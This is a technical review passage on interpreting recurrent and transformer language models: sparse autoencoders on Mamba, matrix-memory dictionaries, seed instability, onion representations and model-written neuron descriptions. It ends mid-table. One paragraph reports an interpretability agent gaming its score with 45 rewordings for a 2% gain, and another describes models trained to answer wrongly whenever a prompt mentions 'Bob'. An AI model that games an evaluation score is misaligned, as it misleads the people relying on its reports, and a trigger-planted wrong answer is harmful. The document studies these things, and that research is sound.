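Researchers interpret a trained dictionary entry by reading the passages where it is most active, though these can mislead in the same ways as a unit's top examples. They can also multiply the entry's decoder column by the model's output matrix to see which tokens' scores it raises, or add the column to the model's activations and see how the output changes. Because a dictionary may have tens of thousands of entries, researchers often use language models to label them.

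### Comparing Mamba with transformers

Most SAEs for recurrent language models decompose the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds its output to. The recurrent state stays inside a layer, so only what the layer reads out of the state reaches the residual stream. Transformers also have a residual stream, so SAE features from the two architectures can be compared directly.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same dataset. They trained an SAE with 24,576 entries after every layer of both models and ran a million tokens through them. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They then repeated the search with other sets of features in place of Mamba's.

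| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs trained on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| A Pythia model trained from a different random seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| A random SAE of matching size and sparsity | below 0.2 |

Changing the architecture lowers the average match by only 0.044 more than changing the model's seed does, so the two models seem to have largely similar features. Retraining the SAEs alone lowers the average from a perfect 1 to 0.806. Changing both the seed and the architecture lowers it further, but by a smaller amount, so retraining the SAEs adds more disagreement than the differences between the models do. Individual neurons matched much less well, averaging 0.291.

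More than a quarter of the Pythia features had a match above 0.95, but these mostly respond to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. More complex features scored lower even when they shared a theme with their match, because the examples that most activated one might only weakly activate the other. For this reason, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that belonged to just one architecture.

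Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) reported in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* that 99.98% of the features in Mamba-130M aligned with a feature in a smaller Pythia model. They scored each pair of features by the intersection over union (IoU) of the sets of tokens on which the two were active. The highest score for any pair was 0.41, and they set the threshold for alignment at 0.35 after seeing the range of scores. They had no random baseline. Two unrelated features that were each active on 54% of tokens would have an IoU of 0.37 by chance, so these scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often the features were active.

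One Mamba feature in the study was active on times in tables, slashes in web addresses and the hyphen in "K-12", while its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state may force unrelated formatting into one feature. But the Mamba dictionary had 12,288 entries and the Pythia dictionary had 32,768, so Mamba's may have had too few entries to represent each kind of formatting separately.

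Methods that start from labelled examples also work on recurrent networks. In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) tested three methods on Mamba and RWKV, another modern recurrent architecture. One was steering, which adds the average difference between activations on examples with and without a behaviour. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba 2.8B, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer. Another method, the tuned lens, predicts the next token from intermediate layers. Its predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers.

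For the third, they trained models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt mentioned "Bob". Linear probes trained on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" could still pick out the right answers to hard "Bob" questions. A logistic regression probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent state. They took RWKV's state after an instruction to write in French, subtracted its state after an instruction to write in English, and added half the difference once, just before the response. The model then told a story in French. They applied ordinary steering at every generated token, but a single change to the state can last because the state carries it forward. They did not test methods for tracing how one feature produces another.

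### Tracing features through a Mamba block

Wang and colleagues traced the mechanism behind one behaviour, called induction. Language models often predict B after a sequence of the form A B … A. In transformers, one attention head passes information about A to the position of B, and a later head finds that position when A appears again.

Mamba does something similar without attention heads. Before its input reaches the recurrent state, a short convolution mixes each token with the few tokens before it. Patching showed that the state in layer 17 mattered most for induction. Changing the state's input at the token after B, where the convolution combines A and B, sharply lowered the score for B. Changing it elsewhere, including at B itself, had no substantial effect. Wang and colleagues call this one-token delay "off-by-one". They saw signs of it in another task but could not explain why it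 develops.

A quotation feature with this delay would switch on one token after the opening mark and off one token after the closing mark. Comparing it with unshifted labels would give errors at both ends of every quotation, so a search that scores a recurrent state against labels should also try labels shifted by one token.

An SAE describes activations at one point in the network but not what a layer does to them. A transcoder uses the same kind of sparse dictionary to predict a layer's output from its input. *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* trains a transcoder for each Mamba block. In a transformer, a transcoder usually approximates only the part of a layer that processes each token separately, but Mamba combines this processing with its memory, so a Mambacoder has to approximate the whole block.

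To estimate how much a feature contributes to one in a later layer, the method multiplies the earlier feature's activation by the dot product of its decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction. If the activation is 2 and the dot product is 0.3, the contribution is 0.6. To find which earlier token a feature depends on, the method traces each token's contribution through the recurrence, including the decay at each step. It treats the convolution and the output gate as scaling factors, which the post describes as a crude approximation.

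In a four-layer Mamba trained on children's stories, the top prediction after "I'm so" was "excited". After "I like to eat toasts for breakfast. I'm so", it was "hungry", and feature 3498 in layer 1 became active. Activating this feature on the short prompt changed the prediction to "hungry", and activating it during storytelling produced stories about food. The tracing method linked the feature to the word "eat" through one channel of the previous layer's recurrence.

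This is good evidence that the feature affects the output. Switching it off in the toast prompt would also show whether the model needs it there. But the example began with a prompt that someone chose, so it gives little evidence of how many other features are equally clear.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* also uses what it calls a sparse autoencoder, but uses it to compress Mamba's 768 dimensions into a compact summary of 230. It then applies a separate dictionary-learning step with 512 entries. A large dictionary is meant to give each of many overlapping features its own entry, which compression to fewer dimensions cannot do.

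The paper's main practical result is that amplifying activations in a layer where information seems to pass through a bottleneck raised scores by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. This does not require naming features. The gain suggests that the layer limits performance, but in Mamba-130M the selection step chose 668 of 768 candidate subspaces (87%), so it did not isolate a small set of functions.

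### Learning how long a feature lasts

A standard SAE processes each token separately, so nothing in its training favours features that last. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, give each dictionary entry a memory:

sₜ = λsₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)zₜ

Here zₜ is the entry's activation at the current token, and sₜ is the value the decoder uses. Each entry learns its own λ, between 0 and 0.999. The value halves about every seven tokens with λ = 0.9, and about every 693 with λ = 0.999. This makes the SAE itself a simple recurrent network, with λ as a fixed forget gate.

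Luo and colleagues tested the method on two transformers, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Most entries learned short memories, and a few learned long ones. A probe using only the slowest entries predicted a text's subject nearly as well as one using entries chosen with subject labels. Researchers can therefore use λ to find entries that may hold long-lasting information, without needing a list of topics.

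However, λ measures how gradually an entry fades, which can differ from how long the model keeps the information. If the model's activations indicate at every token that a quotation is still open, an entry with a low λ could stay active throughout the quotation and switch off promptly at the end. An entry with a high λ would stay partly active after the closing mark, because nothing can reset it. Ranking entries by λ would therefore be more likely to find topics, which fade gradually, than quotations.

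### Dictionary entries for a matrix memory

In Gated DeltaNet, the matrix-state layer used in Qwen3.5 models, each token adds a matrix to the state. The number in row i and column j of this matrix is kᵢ × vⱼ, where k is a key vector and v is a value vector. For example, k = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1) produce the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). Every row is a multiple of v, so the matrix has rank 1.

A later token reads the memory by multiplying it by a query vector q, which returns v times the dot product of q and k. The query (1, 0) returns (3, 1), while (2, −1) returns (0, 0) because it is at right angles to k. The key therefore determines which queries retrieve v.

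*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) trains an SAE to rebuild a whole 128-by-128 state using up to 32 of the SAE's 2,048 entries at a time. Each entry is built from two vectors of 128 numbers, which gives it the same rank-1 form as a token's write. A standard SAE could treat the state as one long list of numbers, but each entry would then be an arbitrary matrix that might blend many tokens' writes, so swapping it for one write would not be a fair test.

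To test the entries, Young took a position where the SAE is active, replaced the model's own write with the most active entry at the strength the SAE gives it, and let the model continue. Young then measured how far the predicted token probabilities moved from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. One other run deleted the write without replacing it, and another inserted a random entry at the same strength.

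| Layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Learned entry | Write deleted | Random entry | Learned entry beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The middle columns give the median divergence. Across all three layers, the learned entry kept the output closer to the original than deletion did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. On Mamba-2, with entries shaped like that model's own updates, it did so at 88.1% of 2,500 positions. Random entries did worse than deletion, so the learned directions matter.

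Beating deletion is a low standard, though, because even a tiny improvement counts. In layers 1 and 17, the median divergence with the learned entry was still more than 70% of the median after deletion. The entries contain part of what the model writes, but in those layers they are poor substitutes for it.

The benefit of rank-1 training is also unclear. Young trained a standard SAE on the flattened state, then took the main rank-1 component of each entry. On layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, this did as well as WriteSAE (91.4% against 91.3%). In a similar comparison on Mamba-2, WriteSAE did better (82.9% against 76.3%). On RWKV-7, neither method did better than chance. A replacement for a Gated DeltaNet write must have rank 1, but the SAE doesn't always have to learn rank-1 entries.

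Young also derived a formula for how a small rank-1 change to the memory affects a later token's score. It multiplies three numbers: how much of the change survives the forget gates, how well the later query matches the change, and how strongly the retrieved vector favours the token. The formula closely fitted the measured effects on layer 9 (median R² of 0.98), using a scale factor fitted separately for each combination of prompt, entry and token. In 2,000 trials of single writes designed to favour a chosen token, it predicted the direction of the effect 84.6% of the time, but the sizes it predicted had a correlation of only 0.16 with the measured sizes.

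Young came closer to showing what some entries do by amplifying them while the model generated text. In this test, which used a variant of the method on Qwen3.5-4B, amplifying the entries most active at sentence boundaries reduced the average number of line breaks in 400 tokens from 16.8 to 11.2, while amplifying random entries raised it to 19.0. In another layer, amplifying the entries most associated with proper nouns did not change how often the model wrote capitalised words.

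The paper reports several negative results. Only 316 of the 2,048 entries in the main dictionary were active on the validation text. A different sparsity rule left 16 entries inactive, but about 1,142 entries, more than half of the dictionary, were active at a time. When Young retrained the dictionary with other random seeds, each broad type had a similar number of entries, but fewer than 1% of individual entries reappeared.

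In one layer of the 4B model, replacement beat deletion at 48% of 600 positions, which is chance level. The dictionary for this layer had a lower reconstruction error than the one for the 0.8B model, so Young concluded that insufficient training was not the cause. Dictionary entries can add up to the right state even if none of them resembles a single write.

### Features that change with the seed

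If two SAEs trained on the same activations learn different features, neither can be a complete list of the network's features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether this happens with transformers in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the entries of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

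Runs with different seeds shared 42% of 32,768 dictionary entries in Pythia-160M and 30% of about 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. Within Pythia, larger dictionaries overlapped less, so adding entries does not make the runs learn the same list. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in legal citations, so a single run can miss interpretable features.

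These percentages are not directly comparable with Young's figure of under 1%, which used a stricter threshold of 0.9. They also look worse than the average correlation of 0.806 that Wang and colleagues found between SAEs trained on the same model, but Wang and colleagues compared activations and allowed several features to share a match. They also mainly used SAEs with an L1 penalty, which Paulo and Belrose found more stable than TopK SAEs.

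Unstable features, which reappear in few training runs, may matter less than stable ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. Most features appeared in nearly every run or almost none, and the average rate was about 75%. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity.

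Another reply is that different runs may describe the same information along different axes. One SAE might use the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another uses (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The two pairs share no direction but span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable entries, taken together, occupied a similar region of the activation space in every run, although their individual directions changed.

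The evidence supports both replies for the transformer studied, but it does not support treating one dictionary as the definitive list of features. A researcher can make discoveries more reliable by training several SAEs and keeping the entries that recur, though this misses some features that are real but rare. The evidence for the replies is weaker in recurrent states. Young showed that the numbers of broad types recur, but did not show that the unstable entries cover the same region each time.

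### Reconstruction is not explanation

A low reconstruction error shows that the dictionary has captured most of the activation, but not that its entries correspond to separate steps in the network's computation. Young's 4B result is an example. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite work in which even SAEs trained on transformers with random weights produced entries with plausible descriptions, much as probes could detect full stops in a translation model with random weights. An entry with a plausible description may therefore reflect only patterns in the text.

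In some recurrent networks, single units explain the network better than an SAE does. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied a network that plays a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Its hidden state has 32 units, or channels, for each square of the board. The researchers trained SAEs on these channels and selected ones that explained more than 90% of the variance and had features they could interpret by eye. Every interpretable feature they found already had its own channel. For features that represented the player's actions, the SAEs' F1 scores were on average 5.9% lower than the channels'.

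*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later explained much of how the same kind of network plans in terms of individual channels. High activity at a square in one of these channels means that a box there will move in the channel's assigned direction. The learned weights between the channels extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An SAE trained on the same state would have added approximation error to features that were already separate.

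Defenders of SAEs can point to intervention tests, which provide evidence that reconstruction cannot for individual features such as the hunger feature and the sentence-boundary entries. These results do not validate the rest of a dictionary, because the same kind of test failed for the proper-noun entries. The Sokoban result also suggests scoring single units alongside SAE features before assuming that a network needs a learned dictionary.

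### Sequences stored by magnitude

SAEs also assume that each feature has its own direction. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small recurrent networks that break this assumption. The networks were GRUs trained to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. The whole sequence had to pass through the hidden state.

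The obvious way for a network to repeat a sequence is to store the token at each position in its own set of directions in the state. The researchers tested this by replacing the part of the state that should hold a given position and checking whether the network repeated the edited sequence. They also tested whether the state stored pairs of neighbouring tokens. The largest networks passed both tests. The smallest failed both, even though they could repeat the sequences with at least 95% accuracy.

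The researchers then looked at the gates by eye. In a large network, different gates closed sharply at different positions, which stored each token in separate units. In a small network, all the gates closed gradually and together, which suggested that the network stored every token in the same space, each at a smaller scale than the last.

The network stores each token's position as the size of that token's contribution to the state, much as 3.14 stores the sequence 3, 1, 4. If a and b are the directions for two tokens, the sequence "a b" might become 1 × a + 0.1 × b, and "b a" would become 0.1 × a + 1 × b. The network first outputs the token with the largest contribution, then receives it as the next input. It can then subtract that token from its state, which leaves the next token with the largest contribution. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network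 removes one layer at a time.

They tested the idea by learning a direction for each token and a scale for each position, then using these to swap one token for another in the state.

| Units in the GRU | Separate directions for positions | Separate directions for pairs | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
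| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the 64-unit network, holding the scale parameters fixed reduced the onion method's accuracy to 21%. Neither linear probes nor probes with a hidden layer could decode the whole sequence at once from such a network. Decoding it required a probe that removed the tokens one by one.

An SAE might reconstruct such a state perfectly and still mislead a reader. Suppose it has one entry for a and one for b. Both would be active for "a b" and for "b a", and only their strengths would differ, so someone who looked only at which entries were active would see the tokens but not their order. For "a a", the two contributions would add up to 1.1 × a, so the reader could tell that there were two tokens only from the exact strength of one entry.

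The GRUs with 512 or more units did use separate directions for each position, which partly supports the common reply that real networks are large enough to avoid onion representations. But the onion edits also worked on those networks, so a successful edit does not prove that a network uses only that representation. Whether a network is large enough also depends on the task. This one requires a network to distinguish 270 combinations of token and position, while a language model has to represent far more features. Csordás and colleagues did not test language models or state-space models, so their results do not show how common onion representations are outside this task. Still, the results show that a search limited to directions can miss a working memory completely. In this case, inspecting the gates by eye provided the hypothesis that the linear methods could not.

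## Descriptions of units written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to describe what units respond to. The model writes a description from a unit's activations, so researchers don't have to supply a list of behaviours. Checking whether the description is right has turned out to be harder than producing it.

### Predicting activations from a description

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to use language models to describe units and score the descriptions. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) outline the method in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. An "explainer" model takes passages marked with the unit's activation at each token and writes a short description. A "simulator" model then uses only the description and some text to predict the unit's activation at each token.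 The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

Suppose a unit reads a space followed by *"yes"*, one character at a time, and activations run from 0 to 10.

| | space | " | y | e | s | " | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "inside quotation marks" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.997 |
| Predicted from "first letter after a quotation mark" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |

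To calculate the correlation, we subtract each row's mean from its values, multiply the two rows position by position, and add up the products. We then divide this total by the square root of the product of the two rows' sums of squared deviations. The correlation is 130/√(113.3 × 150) for the first description and 46.7/√(113.3 × 83.3) for the second.

The description "any letter of the alphabet" would also score 0.997 here, because it makes the same predictions as "inside quotation marks". Only text with letters outside quotations can distinguish the two descriptions. The correlation also does not depend on scale, so predictions of 1 instead of 10 would get the same score.

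The choice of text matters a great deal. Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 passages through the network and gave the explainer the 20 that activated the neuron most. They computed many of their scores on a mixture of top passages and random ones, because a rarely active neuron gives the simulator little to predict on random text alone.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, explain how a wrong description can get a perfect score when it is tested on five top passages and five random ones. For example, a neuron might be active only on "2000" but be described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". The top passages all contain "2000", so the test can reveal the mistake only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The description would almost always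 pass, despite being wrong about one of its two years.

### The first results, on GPT-2

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a transformer from 2019. OpenAI, where they worked, reported in a summary that more than 1,000 of the descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people. Scores were lower in later layers and much lower for larger networks.

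Some of the low scores arose because the neurons were hard to describe. GPT-4 could describe a direction well when a clear one was available. Bills and colleagues also searched for such directions by repeatedly describing a direction and adjusting it to fit the simulator's predictions. In layer 10, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. However, because the search optimised the directions for this score, the result does not show that the network uses them.

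They also proposed a stricter score based on the network's output. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how far the output moves, then compares this with the effect of fixing the neuron at its mean:

score = 1 − (change with predicted values) / (change with the mean)

If the predictions move the output by 0.02 and the mean moves it by 0.08, the score is 0.75. This score took a lot of computation, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

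### Stricter tests and the replies to them

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They asked another language model for words and phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences, and on average 64% of the phrases activated the neuron (precision). They also collected text that activated the neuron, and on average the description covered 50% of it (recall). One neuron described as "days of the week" was inactive on a sentence about Thursday but active on one about Philadelphia. Within this high-scoring group, descriptions with higher original scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

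Huang and colleagues' second test used patching, which copies neuron activations from one prompt into another. For example, a model that reads "The year after 2023 is" should answer 2024. If a set of neurons represents the year, copying in their activations from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They tested numbers, verbs, times and places this way, choosing neurons whose descriptions mentioned the concept being tested. On most tasks, patching these neurons had about as much effect as patching random ones. Patching neurons whose activations correlated best with the concept had a far larger effect, so the descriptions had missed neurons that a simple correlation could find.

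One reply is that Bills and colleagues never claimed to describe what neurons do to the output. OpenAI says this in its summary and gives the example of a neuron active on full stops, which might signal that a capital letter comes next or help to count sentences. This is a fair defence of the original claim, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the descriptions to edit or steer a model.

Another reply is that single neurons were the wrong thing to describe, as Huang and colleagues also suspect. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that forcing one description onto a polysemantic neuron produces a vague generalisation. SAE features do better, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports an average precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.64 for their descriptions. The tests differ, so the comparison with Huang and colleagues is rough, but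 precision seems to have improved more than recall. The 2025 paper attributes the low recall to descriptions that reflect only the strongest examples.

Neither reply addresses vague wording. More than 30% of the GPT-2 descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues point out that "pizza and related food items" might mean all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza, and the two readings lead to different predictions. They suggest writing explanations in a programming language instead.

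### Cheaper scores and better describers

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced the simulator's token-by-token predictions with yes-or-no questions. In "detection", a language model reads a description and decides which passages activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it sees passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens activate the feature. The two tests reveal different mistakes. If a feature is active on *said* only after a quotation, the description "the word *said*" could score well on fuzzing but would score worse on detection, because it also fits passages where the feature is inactive.

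With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, detection cost $588 per 100,000 features and fuzzing cost $676. Simulation cost $3,600 in its cheaper form and $18,700 in the form that works without access to the model's token probabilities. Writing the descriptions cost about $20 per 100,000 features, so even detection cost roughly 30 times as much. Detection and fuzzing scores were not noticeably worse than simulation scores. Across 81 descriptions that people had also rated, the rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

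Paulo and colleagues also varied which examples they gave the explainer. Descriptions based only on the examples with the strongest activations were concise, but they failed on passages where the feature was weakly active. Descriptions based on examples from the whole range of activations covered more of these passages, though some were too broad to be useful.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research group Transluce also described neurons, but tried to improve the explainer, the model that writes the descriptions. They generated 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted its activations on held-out text. Scores could vary widely between candidates. For one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, "official documentation" scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. They trained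 a small model to predict activations from descriptions, then trained the explainer on the best descriptions. This let them describe all 458,752 neurons in Llama's feed-forward layers, at about $0.046 each. Like Bills and colleagues, they scored the descriptions mostly on top examples, so the scores are little guide to how well the descriptions predict weaker activations.

### Describing what a unit does to the output

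Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, addressed the other half of the criticism by giving the explainer information about outputs. They listed the tokens whose scores the feature changes most, found either from the output matrix or by amplifying the feature. For one feature, the activating text was about competition in business, while the tokens it promoted were about war. Together, but not separately, these suggest phrases such as *trade war* and *bidding war*.

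Each description was scored on two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five activated it more on average. The output test used three sets of texts, one generated while amplifying the feature and two while amplifying random features. A language model then had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

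Descriptions from activating text did better on the input test, and descriptions from outputs usually did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best. On Gemma 2, they improved on the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. However, the input test is lenient, because a description passes even if the feature is active on only one of the five sentences, provided the average is higher.

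The output-based descriptions also helped find inputs that activated "dead" features, which had never been active on the text used to study them. Among these features, 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in the feed-forward layers became active on at least one prompt built from the tokens they promoted or suppressed, or from descriptions of those tokens.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect their methods to struggle with features that are hard to express as words, such as position. A line-length cell is an example. Its clearest effect on the output would be to make a line break more likely, so the description might be "line breaks" and not mention counting.

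### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the correct description of a real unit, so in *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than 2,000 functions with known rules and asked language models to work out each rule. Some functions did arithmetic or rearranged strings. Others scored words for their association with a topic, or returned facts such as a country's capital, sometimes with an exception for one region.

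The best agent, based on GPT-4, chose its own inputs and revised its hypotheses after seeing the outputs. It failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It usually captured the overall behaviour but made mistakes in the details. For example, one function stays near 9.7, falls steeply around x = 5.7, and then stays near 0.7. The agent found both levels but placed the fall between −6 and 0, although its own measurements included 8.05 at x = 5 and 1.23 at x = 7. At x = 3, its description gives 0.7, while the true value is about 9.67.

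On the string functions, the agent's success rate depended heavily on the test. It was 82% when an evaluator had to match the agent's description to one of three input–output pairs, but 23% when Schwettmann and colleagues ran the agent's code for the same functions and required exact matches.

Giving GPT-4 ten starting examples, two of them related to the function, made a large difference on the word functions.

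| GPT-4's success rate | Agent chooses all inputs | Fixed examples only | Fixed examples, then experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words associated with a topic | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Factual relations | 78% | 74% | 92% |

Without examples, the agents tended to try common words such as *apple* and *dog*, from which they could learn nothing about a function that responds only to arachnids. Top examples can therefore be a good starting point, though they are poor evidence that a description is correct. For factual relations, the experiments added 18 percentage points to GPT-4's score from the examples alone.

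### Agents that run experiments

More recent agents can use the same tools as a human researcher. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes agents that choose among probes, SAEs and causal interventions as they investigate a network.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 84 small transformers that implement known programs. For each of 163 components, such as an attention head, the agent inspected activations, proposed a role, and tested the proposal by ablation or patching. If the test refuted the proposal, the agent tried another. It then assigned the component to one of five categories and described its role in words. After describing all the components, it described the task of the whole circuit.

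| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The agents chose the right category more often than the 44% expected from always picking the most common one, so they clearly learned something about the components. Their descriptions were much less reliable than their categories. The stronger models usually started with reasonable hypotheses, and most failures came later, from incomplete tests, faulty code or hypotheses left unresolved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of ten components in a circuit for adding three numbers that Llama 3 8B had learned in training, rather than one built for testing.

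Running experiments does not always lead to better explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on six circuits that researchers had already explained. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per component, but its explanations matched the published ones about as well as those of a model that answered after seeing one fixed set of results. The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, also showed signs of having memorised the published answer for at least one task. Khan and colleagues used artificial circuits partly to avoid this problem.

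Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report better results for repeated testing. Their agent wrote 12 prompts that should activate a feature and 12 that should not, then revised its description based on the results. After up to four rounds, a revised description ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But these percentages compare the best of several revisions with a single original. If all five descriptions were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. Individual cases are more convincing. For one feature, the original description was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, while the revisions identified informal French.

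### Comparing people and machines

Choi and colleagues compared automatic descriptions of neurons with human ones. Their best human annotator described 100 neurons in six hours, or 3.6 minutes each, and could revise each description after seeing its score. The human descriptions averaged 0.55 on held-out text, compared with 0.61 for the automatic ones. The automatic method described each neuron twice, once for positive and once for negative activations. At the annotator's speed, writing both descriptions for every neuron in the network would take about 55,000 hours, or more than 27 years of full-time work. The automatic descriptions cost about $21,000.

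The comparison of quality is less clear than the comparison of cost. The annotator tried an average of three descriptions per neuron, while the program chose from 25. Choi and colleagues had also trained their simulator on automatic descriptions. With an untrained simulator, the scores were closer, at 0.38 and 0.34.

In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne found a much larger gap between human and automatic descriptions, but doubted that it reflected a difference in quality. They compared three sets of descriptions for 27 SAE features in Gemma 2. The average score was 83.8% for a standard automatic pipeline, 81.6% for an agent with tools for running experiments, and 67.6% for human experts. The experts had tried to cover weak activations and exceptions, which made their descriptions harder for the scoring model to apply. For one feature, the description "The phrase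 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while a human description that also covered *thus far* and *to date* scored 59%.

The agent also learned to tailor its descriptions to the score. In one run, it tried 45 rewordings of a description for a 2% gain without doing any further experiments. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, far more than a single description. But a manual check of the standard pipeline had found 19 of 50 descriptions inadequate, including seven that missed a feature's role in predicting the next token, so the average score can evidently be high even when many descriptions are bad.

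Human labels can also be inaccurate. Haklay and colleagues checked an attention head that earlier researchers had labelled as attending to the previous token. On 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. Scoring descriptions against published human labels can therefore count a correct description as a mistake, though using a language model as the judge may bias the comparison towards machine-written descriptions.

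### Recurrent networks

No published study appears to have scored model-written descriptions of units in an LSTM, a GRU or a state-space model. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), an earlier version of the study that steered Mamba and RWKV, tested other methods. The basic procedure needs only text and one activation per token, so it does not require a transformer, but the existing pipelines would not suit the best-known recurrent units.

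Paulo and colleagues give the explainer passages of 32 tokens, and expect this to work badly for features that stay active over longer stretches. In a character-level network, 32 tokens are 32 characters. For a quotation of 230 characters, about three quarters of the 32-character windows that overlap it contain neither quotation mark. A unit that tracks quotations would be active throughout these windows, but nothing in the text would explain why. Parkhamchuk and Payne also found that language models have difficulty spotting patterns in individual letters, such as tokens that end in *u*.

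Output-based descriptions would have a different limitation: they would miss a unit's effects through other units. For example, unit 1150 in the LSTM that handles verb agreement acts partly through the gates of other units, but multiplying its direction by the output matrix would show only its direct effect on the next word.

The hand-built quotation cell would make a useful first test, because we know the right answer and an agent could find it only by trying text with unbalanced quotation marks.

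## Extracting automata, programs and formulas from whole networks

Scores, ablations and descriptions produce claims about parts of a network. Another line of work tries to replace the whole network with something readable that gives the same outputs, such as a table of states, a short program or an equation. Researchers don't have to label individual units, and they can test the replacement by comparing its output with the network's on any input. This makes it easier to prove wrong than a unit's label, which can be roughly right.

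### A two-state automaton for quotations

A finite automaton has a finite list of states and a table that gives the next state for each pair of state and input. Two states are enough to track whether text is inside straight quotation marks.

| State | Output | Next state after a quotation mark | Next state after any other character |
|---|---|---|---|
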